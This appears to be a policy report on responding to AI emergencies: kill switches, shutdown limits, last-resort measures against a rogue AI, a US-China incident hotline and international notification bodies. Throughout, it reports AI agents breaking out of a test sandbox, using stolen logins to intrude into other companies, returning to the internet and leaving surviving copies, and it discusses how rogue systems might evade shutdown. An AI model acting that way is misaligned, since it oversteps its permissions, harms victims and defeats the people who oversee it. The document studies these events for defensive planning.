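The two types are hard to tell apart during an incident. Gruetzemacher calls doing so very important but does not explain how. OpenAI's rebuild of the package store in early July resembled a circuit-breaker, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. A responder who cannot tell the types apart should probably assume that the system will try again, and keep it off until somebody has looked at what it was doing.

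His rule for moving up a class also needs care. He suggests that harsher measures become justified when the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would cause. Suppose the agents have done $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and closing the networks they use would cost $50 billion. The damage passes $50 billion during the sixth day. If a government waits until then to close the networks, the total cost is about $100 billion, compared with about $51 billion if it acts at once.

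The cost-loss rule that forecasters use handles this better, because it counts the harm that action would still prevent. If the damage would reach $1,024 billion after ten days, closing the networks immediately is worthwhile when there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the damage will keep growing at that rate. Officials would have to guess that chance, and an official who guesses too high could close the networks unnecessarily and cause $50 billion of damage.

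### What a shutdown can reach

The House bill would require a developer to maintain a kill switch, meaning the ability to stop a model from taking new requests, block accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable particular skills or turn the model off completely. The government could order these steps in proportion to the danger, but the company would carry them out, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

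Other things that a government might want to switch off belong to other people:

| What to switch off | Who controls it | What else would stop | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test or an internal model | The developer | Its own research | Copies outside the company |
| A model's public service | The developer | Customers' work that relies on it | Agents that run on other models |
| Rented servers | Cloud companies, often in several countries | Possibly other customers' services | Accounts nobody has linked to the agents |
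| A whole data centre | Its owner or the power company | Everything else it hosts | Copies at other sites |
| A region's networks | Telecoms companies and governments | Payments, hospital systems and the responders' own communications | Programs on machines that still have power |

Even a small shutdown can be harder than it looks. In July, OpenAI tried to shut down every version of its research model but at first missed one.

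Switching off a popular model would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that work that relies on a model could break down overnight. Smaller companies are more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few frontier models. The House bill tries to limit the disruption by letting the government require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. That works only if the earlier version does not have the same fault, and a flaw from training might well be in both.

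The main limit on a shutdown is that copies of the AI may be outside the company's control. A shutdown order binds the company that receives it, but it won't stop a thief with stolen weights or shut down a server that AI agents rented under a false name. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments to strengthen the protection of model weights, because a company can still delete copies that never leave it.

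Anyone can download an open-weight model, so governments would have no single owner to order to act. People can also modify these models without oversight, so a problem may go unnoticed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the general point that once a dangerous system has been trained, governments have to concentrate on where it runs. Cloud companies could refuse to host a named model, which would matter for the largest models because they need many specialised chips, but would do little about models small enough to run on an office computer. Ya Libnan reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can deal with rogue AI built on open models.

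In the invented case, the American government could order the developer to stop, but not the cloud companies in the other two countries. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a widely spread incident without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Existing arrangements could cover some cases. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis procedures to financial shocks caused by AI. Trouble at several banks would count as such a shock.

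### Last resorts

If agents had spread around the world and threatened the survival of a government or of humanity, closing accounts would not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics an AI system needs. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse could take 50 to 100 explosions, and nobody knows how much equipment would survive, because ordinary buildings give some protection. The pulse would probably wreck power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack on them.

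Another option is to shut down the internet. It has no central switch, and much of it lies beyond the reach of any one government, so a complete shutdown is probably impossible. Even a partial one would disrupt hospitals, banks and public safety, and the people trying to find and remove the AI system would have to coordinate without the internet. A capable system might also find ways to keep communicating. At best, Vermeer argues, a shutdown would contain the system, but people would still have to remove it by other means.

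He also considers specialised AI tools that would hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These would cause less collateral damage, but they do not exist yet, might not work against a sophisticated opponent and could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer sensibly concludes that governments should focus on prevention and joint planning. When officials know where a system is running, cutting power to a group of data centres does less harm than any of his three options. He left such local measures out of his study because he was looking for global ones, but few plausible emergencies would begin everywhere at once.

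Gruetzemacher would reserve measures on this scale for the imminent disempowerment of humanity. The measures would need extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. He admits that such evidence may not arrive in time, and suggests that standing orders may be needed for when nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Such orders would be very dangerous, because a storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut off communications, and carrying out the orders would then add a blackout.

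### Making sure it is over

Containment only stops the damage from growing. Gruetzemacher distinguishes it from neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions, because otherwise the incident could start again. After an accident, neutralisation may be as easy as disabling the mechanism that let agents coordinate. But an adversarial system could have left dormant copies on other people's devices, so he suggests first restarting computers in a restricted safe mode. The surest method is to replace the affected networks and computers, though he doubts anybody would pay for this unless the damage had been enormous.

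California's proposal would require the state to lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. A contained system poses no imminent danger, so under a strict reading, it could be switched back on before investigators had finished. The law would need to let an order continue for a limited time while they checked for surviving copies.

The House bill would also preserve evidence for investigators by making a developer keep the model's weights and operating records after an order. Officials could verify compliance through audits and on-site inspections. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate every shutdown and update its safety guidance.

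Recovery is easier if people have prepared for it, and Gruetzemacher puts more hope in this preparation, which he calls resilience, than in slowing AI down. He wants power stations to have physical shutdown controls that no software can override, and to require two people on site to restart. He also wants reserves of food and medicine and more robust power supplies, so that a leader who has to shut down infrastructure knows people will get through it. These would also be useful in a flood or a war, which makes them easier to justify than most AI policy.

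He also argues that visible preparation could deter an AI system from trying to take control. This claim is much more speculative, because it assumes the system would weigh its chances and respond to them much as a hostile state would.

### Jobs that nobody has yet

According to both RAND's report and Gruetzemacher's framework, developers will probably notice trouble first and should have internal rules for reporting it. Both also describe the planning as urgent and international coordination as necessary. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because Gruetzemacher set out to extend the RAND work and reviewed Vermeer's paper before RAND published it.

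The two proposals leave different jobs unassigned. Somani and colleagues address their recommendations to governments, developers and AI security institutes in general, and their main recommendations do not say which official should declare an emergency. Gruetzemacher assigns each harsher step to a higher level of authority but does not name the office. He leaves out detection, verification and diplomacy, and says it is unclear which organisation could manage the larger resilience programme.

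These gaps would be serious that weekend. The Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department, the banking regulators and the governor of the company's state could each claim part of the response, and each could reasonably wait for another to act. IFP has asked the White House to set clear roles for the related problem of AI that does AI research. A one-page list of who decides what, with deputies and phone numbers, would cost almost nothing and would not require a new law.

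### China's emergency system

It is clearer who is in charge in China, because the country has had a single framework for emergencies since the early 2000s and is fitting AI into it. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. In April, President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

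*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*) describes China's approach. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, rescue and other response work, and rebuilding. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

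Also in September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency team updated their AI safety framework, which now includes the principle "prevent loss of control". An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added wording on monitoring AI risks. But the framework and the guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security problems.

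They propose frontier safety policies for the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. During prevention, a company would write a policy that names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits it to a safeguard for each. During monitoring, it would test its models against the policy at set intervals, because a model approaching a threshold is a warning sign. Regulators would require these policies. A Shanghai laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have already published a model framework with yellow lines for early warning and red lines that can halt a model's development or release.

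Compulsion matters because companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises. Eight of 20 companies that had signed the Seoul summit's commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the safety frameworks they promised. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. Western companies can also weaken their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

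Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes, so their ideas for the response phase are brief. Companies would withdraw a dangerous model, and cloud companies would cut off the hardware that a system needed to spread. For recovery, Zhang and colleagues recommend inquiries that look for causes without blaming anyone, so that staff speak openly. Such an inquiry would be hard to combine with a lawsuit by the banks in the invented case unless its record was kept separate from the evidence in court.

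China's system had a small test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misread instructions and delete emails or production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut it down if it misbehaved. The state acted quickly where it could give direct orders, but it could not recall software that anyone could download, a limit that also applies to American shutdown orders.

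### Powers that outlast the emergency

Strong emergency powers are themselves a danger, because governments may use them when there is no emergency or keep them after one ends. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case about American governors. Many state laws define a disaster so broadly that any man-made threat to life or property qualifies. A governor may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Such a law might let a governor seize a data centre because of public anxiety about AI.

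During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had allowed the governor to extend an emergency indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and the argument over them had become partisan.

The Cato Institute wants legislators to set limits on emergency powers in advance. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

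The American shutdown proposals contain some of these protections. California would require the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the House bill requires a proportionate one. But under the House bill the secretary who issues an order also hears the first appeal, which is a weak check on an official who wants to punish a particular company. It would be better for a court to hear that appeal, even if the order stayed in force until the judges ruled.

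METR's investigators needed weeks to work out what OpenAI's agents had done, and a government that had to wait for an independent report like theirs would act too late. The evidence required for an emergency order could instead depend on what the order would do. One credible alarm could be enough to pause a single model for a few days. Before an official cut off networks or electricity, or renewed an order that was about to expire, someone independent of both the company and the government would have to confirm the danger.

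## How would the United States and China warn each other?

An emergency order binds only companies a government can reach. If AI agents from an American laboratory got into Chinese computers, or agents from a Chinese laboratory got into American ones, the two governments would have to contact each other quickly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for doing so.

### What the two governments agreed

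After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, each government published a list of results, and the passages on AI are almost identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes a dialogue on risks and benefits and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items but uses the term AI instead of SI.

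SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese list omits the agreement, and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference probably matters little while Washington uses the new term for all AI. But in a dispute, an official who did not want to send a warning could argue that an ordinary agent is not superintelligent.

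Neither list defines an incident, names an office on either side, sets a time limit or explains what a government may withhold. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out the same day that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Neither list includes the national-security threshold that officials had discussed in earlier talks, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

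### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to hold a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*.

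US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of those talks, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the channel as a way for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". That wording goes a little further than the September lists, because it suggests that the country a model belongs to has to send the warning. It is less clear which country that is when an American company runs a Chinese model that anyone can download.

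VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the channel was working. The two governments were due to settle the details at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trade talks have moved faster. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

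| Element | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials met in September, and a second exchange was due in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed, but not known to be working |
| Definition of an incident | Not published |
| Focal points, the offices that would send and receive warnings | Not published |
| Deadline for a notice, and what it may leave out | Not published |
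| Memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | Agreed in principle, to be signed "as soon as possible" |

A more ambitious agreement is unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A notification channel is modest enough to fit within those limits, but officials have not finished designing it.

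### Which incidents, and which offices?

The experts VOA interviewed gave different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI break-in would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's, because the known losses were some datasets and credentials.

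Triolo's trigger is better for early warning, since the receiving country can still act. It would also produce more notices, many of them about harmless events. The governments could deal with this by having technical staff exchange notices of minor cases and keeping the urgent line for agents that are still active or have reached essential services. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

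The United States and Russia divided the work similarly in 2013, when they agreed on how to communicate about cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data. Their nuclear risk reduction centres, already staffed around the clock, would carry urgent questions and notices. A separate voice line would connect senior security officials in a crisis.

The AI talks have no such arrangement yet, and they run through the US Treasury and China's commerce ministry. Neither is an obvious choice to run a line that has to work at any hour. Triolo suggests technical staff who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. China's national computer emergency team already issues warnings about AI agents, so it would be a natural choice to run the Chinese end of the technical line. On the American side, the testing centre CAISI knows the models better than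 the Treasury does, but it would need people on duty at night.

Triolo thinks both governments first need rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, because an office can pass on only the incidents it knows about. The American federal scheme is voluntary and China's incident guidelines are not binding. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, according to Khaleej Times, outside investigators rather than a government reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that was seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

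### What earlier hotlines can teach

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which opened in August 1963 and was tested every hour. They chose a teleprinter over a telephone because written messages gave leaders time to translate and think. An annex to the memorandum specified the cable route, the machines and how the two sides would share the costs. The September 2026 lists have no similar annex.

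AI agents leave less time for warnings than missiles on ships did. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's network in under 13 hours, so a message that took as long as Khrushchev's would have arrived when the break-in was nearly over.

President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, because Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled finding out during the same war that the line ended at the Pentagon, so staff had to connect it to the White House while the Soviet premier waited. Officials should know where a line for AI emergencies ends before they need to use it.

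A second agreement, from September 1971, is closer to what the AI channel needs. It obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is the most useful part, because it means a government can't wait until it has finished investigating to give notice. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Each side had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of war, and either could ask the other for information.

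The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because governments own those weapons and keep count of them, whereas companies run AI agents. In July, OpenAI did not know for a week after the break-in that its own agents were responsible, so a duty to notify immediately would have achieved nothing during that week.

Communication between the American and Chinese militaries has been much less reliable. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between military commanders and two other regular military meetings. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In November 2023, the two presidents agreed to restore these contacts. An article in China-US Focus, an online journal,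 calls an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because the two countries have had trouble communicating in past crises.

This is a serious objection, because Beijing broke off contact when the lines were most needed. It could do the same with the AI channel, especially since that channel grew out of trade talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over new American chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The two governments could reduce the risk by promising in writing to keep the line open during other disputes, and by having technical staff run it day to day. Cutting off two little-known duty desks would send a much weaker message to the other side's voters than cutting off a politically prominent dialogue. Triolo thinks such a channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival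 depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

### A minimum notice

Neither government has published a form for a warning. A first notice could be short enough to write in half an hour and would need to answer four questions. The table shows how an American notice might have looked if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and the notice had been sent on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

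| Question | Example answer on 20 July |
|---|---|
| What happened? | AI agents that a company was testing used stolen logins to enter your company's systems between 11 and 13 July. No person ordered this. |
| Is it contained? | The victim has locked the agents out and the developer has blocked the test. Other versions of the model may still be running. |
| What should you check? | Connections from the attached list of addresses, use of the listed logins, and accounts or programs created since 8 July. |
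| What do we not know? | Whether the agents entered other organisations, and whether they left data or programs elsewhere. |

The answer about containment is the most likely to be wrong. OpenAI overlooked one version of its model until 29 July, so a simple "yes" on 20 July would have misled the other government for nine days. The notice should include who made the assessment and when, and the sender should promise a correction if the assessment changes. Admitting what it does not know also protects the sender, because the other government is less likely to see a later correction as proof of a lie.

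The sender should give first notice within a few hours of having good reason to suspect that an AI system has crossed the border, then send updates at fixed intervals. A longer deadline would give officials time to polish the wording, but the receiver would lose the hours when checking logs and blocking accounts helps most.

A right to ask questions may matter even more than a duty to send notices. The United States could not have sent a notice before 20 July, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have sent Washington the dates and technical traces and asked whether any American laboratory recognised them. American officials could then have asked the few companies able to run such agents. Hugging Face's investigators also found the name of an OpenAI server, and including it in the request would have directed officials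 to the right company.

### When an accident looks like an attack

The channel is mainly meant to prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, likewise warns that countries could easily misinterpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina makes the same point about malfunctioning AI and recommends communication on incidents as one of several narrow areas for cooperation.

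A notice does not settle the question, because a government that had ordered an attack could also claim that an agent had escaped. How far the receiver should believe the notice depends on how often an attacker would send one:

P(attack | notice) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the receiver's estimate, before the notice, of the probability that the intrusion is an attack. The sender would issue such a notice with probability d after a deliberate attack and with probability a after an accident.

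Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. They believe Washington would send a notice calling it an accident after 80 per cent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20 per cent of attacks. A notice would then lower their estimate of the probability of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent. If they thought Washington was just as likely to send one after an attack as after an accident, a notice would not change their estimate.

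The notice therefore has to include something an attacker would not want to give away, such as a list of stolen logins and rented servers, which the victim can use to end the intrusion. If only 5 per cent of attackers would hand over such a list, the probability of an attack falls to about 6 per cent. This is a strong reason to keep the question about what the receiver should check, even when the sender's lawyers would prefer to omit it.

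Trust before the incident also matters. If Chinese officials were already 95 per cent sure of an attack, they would still think one slightly more likely than not after receiving the same detailed notice. The channel would therefore help least during a military crisis.

Once a channel works, the absence of a notice also becomes evidence of an attack. With the first set of numbers, the probability of an attack would rise from 50 to 80 per cent if no notice came. If an American company hid an accident from its own government, the accident could therefore look more hostile than it would have without the channel. The weak reporting rules in both countries are thus a danger to the channel itself. To limit the damage, an office that is asked about an intrusion should at least reply that it doesn't know yet and is checking.

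An honest reply of "this was not ours" could still be wrong, because staff at a testing centre or a finance ministry would not normally know about a secret operation by their own intelligence services. Somebody with access to that information has to approve any statement that a government was not involved. Without that approval, the duty officers should report only what they know, such as which company's agents were responsible.

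### What a warning gives away

Warning a rival that an AI model has broken into a bank also reveals that the model can do it. If the model is unreleased, the warning may be the first outside sign that it exists. This is awkward for Washington because Trump is determined to protect the American lead. "I'm not looking to open it up", he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

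The minimum notice keeps this loss small because it describes what the agents did and which traces they left, and omits the model's name, its test scores and how its developer trained it. The receiver could still learn something from the speed and skill of the attack, but a victim can usually see both in its own records. OpenAI made its incident public the day after it identified its agents, so a notice in that case would have told Beijing very little that it couldn't read in the news a day later.

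Unfixed software flaws are more dangerous to share. In July the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's product. A notice that explained such a flaw before the maker had repaired it would give the other government's hackers a tool. The sender could warn the maker first and tell the other government only to disconnect the product temporarily. The receiver would have less to check, but sharing the details could lead to another attack.

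The receiver takes a risk too, since a detailed reply shows the sender what the receiver's monitoring can and can't detect. The channel should therefore let a government confirm that it has received the notice and acted on it, without reporting what it found.

China still has a reason to exchange warnings. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a Chinese worry that American companies will develop powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. China would probably receive more warnings than it sent, because American companies run more of the most capable models. The United States would learn less from the exchange, but it would gain protection against retaliation for something it did not order. It also has some need for warnings from China because, as Chan told AFP, some Chinese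 models are capable enough to "cause some real trouble".

### Notices sent in bad faith

A government could also send a false or exaggerated notice to slow a rival down. Beijing might report that an American model had got into its power grid and ask Washington to stop the model during the investigation, while Chinese laboratories kept working. Washington could do the same to a Chinese company. Trump told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position", so he would be unlikely to accept a channel that allowed this.

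A country that receives a notice should only have to confirm receipt, investigate and answer within a set time. It would decide for itself whether to pause anything, using evidence from its own companies. A notice claiming that an American model is inside a foreign power grid should include times, network addresses and logins that officials can check against the developer's records within a day. If they find nothing, the model keeps running. A false notice would take a few people a day's work and make the sender harder to believe next time.

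An exaggerated warning is harder to expose than an invented one. For example, an agent may have reached a power company's computers, but only the ones that handle the staff newsletter. The sender of the warning has reason to emphasize the power company, and the developer has reason to call the case trivial. A shared severity scale, based on what the agents reached and what they could have done there, would narrow the disagreement. The two governments don't have one yet. Tsinghua CISS complains that the United States is shaping much of the agenda for the dialogue, so drafting a scale would be a practical place for Beijing to start.

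## Which international body could collect warnings and call states together?

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not help Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government website in June. Other countries also need warnings about escaped agents, and if an agent causes trouble in many places at once, somebody has to bring the governments together. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD recalls asking several years ago, with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who is in charge if something goes wrong with AI. Several international bodies deal with AI, but nobody is in charge yet.

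### What the existing bodies may do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Scientific Panel writes one report a year summarising existing research and can add shorter briefs. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand information from companies or governments and no role in collecting incident reports. Its September brief on the OpenAI case appeared two months after the company made the incident public, which is quick for a scientific body but far too slow for a warning. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report in 2027.

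The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and talked mostly about human rights, children and unequal access to AI, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, hours after the session ended. The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs of each session publish a non-binding summary.

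The network of AI security institutes has the most technical skill. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its members test models together, and some have agreements with the companies that build them. But governments have given the network no formal role in a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, argues for giving it one.

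The G7 and the G20 have political weight but no permanent staff, and their host changes every year. Leaders discussed incident sharing at the G7 summit in France this summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The G7 also has a voluntary framework under which companies describe how they manage risk, but it does not collect warnings. The G20 matters more here because the United States and China both belong to it, and Britain will chair it in 2027. Britain last chaired it in 2009, and that April, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders turned a loose forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board.

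Only the Security Council can bring states together within hours. Each of its 15 members must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, and a veto can block the Council's decisions but not its meetings. However, the Council's job is to deal with threats to peace, and stolen logins at a private company would hardly count as one. According to IPS Journal, many members stressed in September that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

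| Body | Receives confidential warnings? | Investigates? | Calls states together at short notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No, it reviews existing research | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | No, it meets once a year |
| Network of AI security institutes | It has no duty to | Members test models with the companies' consent | No |
| G7 and G20 | No | No | The host could, but there is no set procedure |
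| Security Council | No | It may look into a dispute | Yes, over threats to peace |
| OECD incident monitor | No, it relies on news reports | No | No |

The OECD's monitor is the closest thing to an international record of incidents. It counted about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Because the monitor depends on the news, growing press interest probably explains part of the rise, and the monitor cannot warn anyone about an incident that a company has kept quiet.

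Nobody keeps a list of duty officers in every country, passes warnings to governments that may be affected next, or asks a government that has not reported what it knows. The General Assembly could assign these tasks to the Panel or the Dialogue, since it can reconsider their terms during the session that begins in September 2027. It would also have to find money, because both bodies rely on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions.

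### Notification after Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl reactor explosion two days earlier set off radiation alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. The Soviet government admitted the accident only that evening. By the end of October, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as an example of a disaster that led to an agreement the Cold War had previously blocked.

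The convention requires a government to immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any countries that may be affected when an accident on its territory releases radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The government must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. It must keep this information up to date and answer questions from affected countries. Every country names a contact point staffed around the clock. The convention does not provide for inspectors or penalties.

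Serious accidents are rare, so the record of governments reporting them is short. The most worrying case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. No government reported a release, so other countries learned of it only because the particles drifted over their instruments. Russia denied that its Mayak plant in the Urals was the source, though scientists later concluded that it probably was. The amounts were harmless in Europe, which gave the responsible government an excuse for not reporting the release.

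Copying the convention for AI would be cheap, since it needs only a short text, a list of contacts and a small office. But an agent that works through rented servers under false names is harder to trace than a cloud of ruthenium, so a government could more easily stay silent about it. The convention also has a high threshold. If an AI version kept it, governments would not have to report a breakout attempt that the sandbox stopped, like the one at OpenAI on 8 May, because it would be treated like a nuclear accident that released nothing.

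### The health regulations and Covid-19

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have a lower threshold. Officials who learn of an outbreak assess whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country's national focal point must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.

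With small changes, these questions would work well for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face was unusual and could easily have spread to other countries, so it would have qualified without anyone having to prove a death or a billion dollars of damage.

WHO can act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government concerned to come forward. It can ask that government about them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. An emergency committee of outside experts then advises WHO's director-general, who decides whether to declare an international emergency and makes non-binding recommendations on what countries should do.

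With Covid-19, the first warning worked better than the response. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. They asked China about it on 1 January and received details two days later. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when the virus had reached 18 other countries. Many governments did little in February, and many of those that acted closed their borders, against WHO's advice.

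Wilkinson and colleagues say AI governance must avoid repeating the failures of the COVID-19 response. They blame WHO's lack of enforcement powers, national rivalry over vaccines, and arguments about where the virus came from, which made it easier for governments to accuse each other than to cooperate. The response to an AI incident could fail in the same way, because governments would first ask whose agent caused it.

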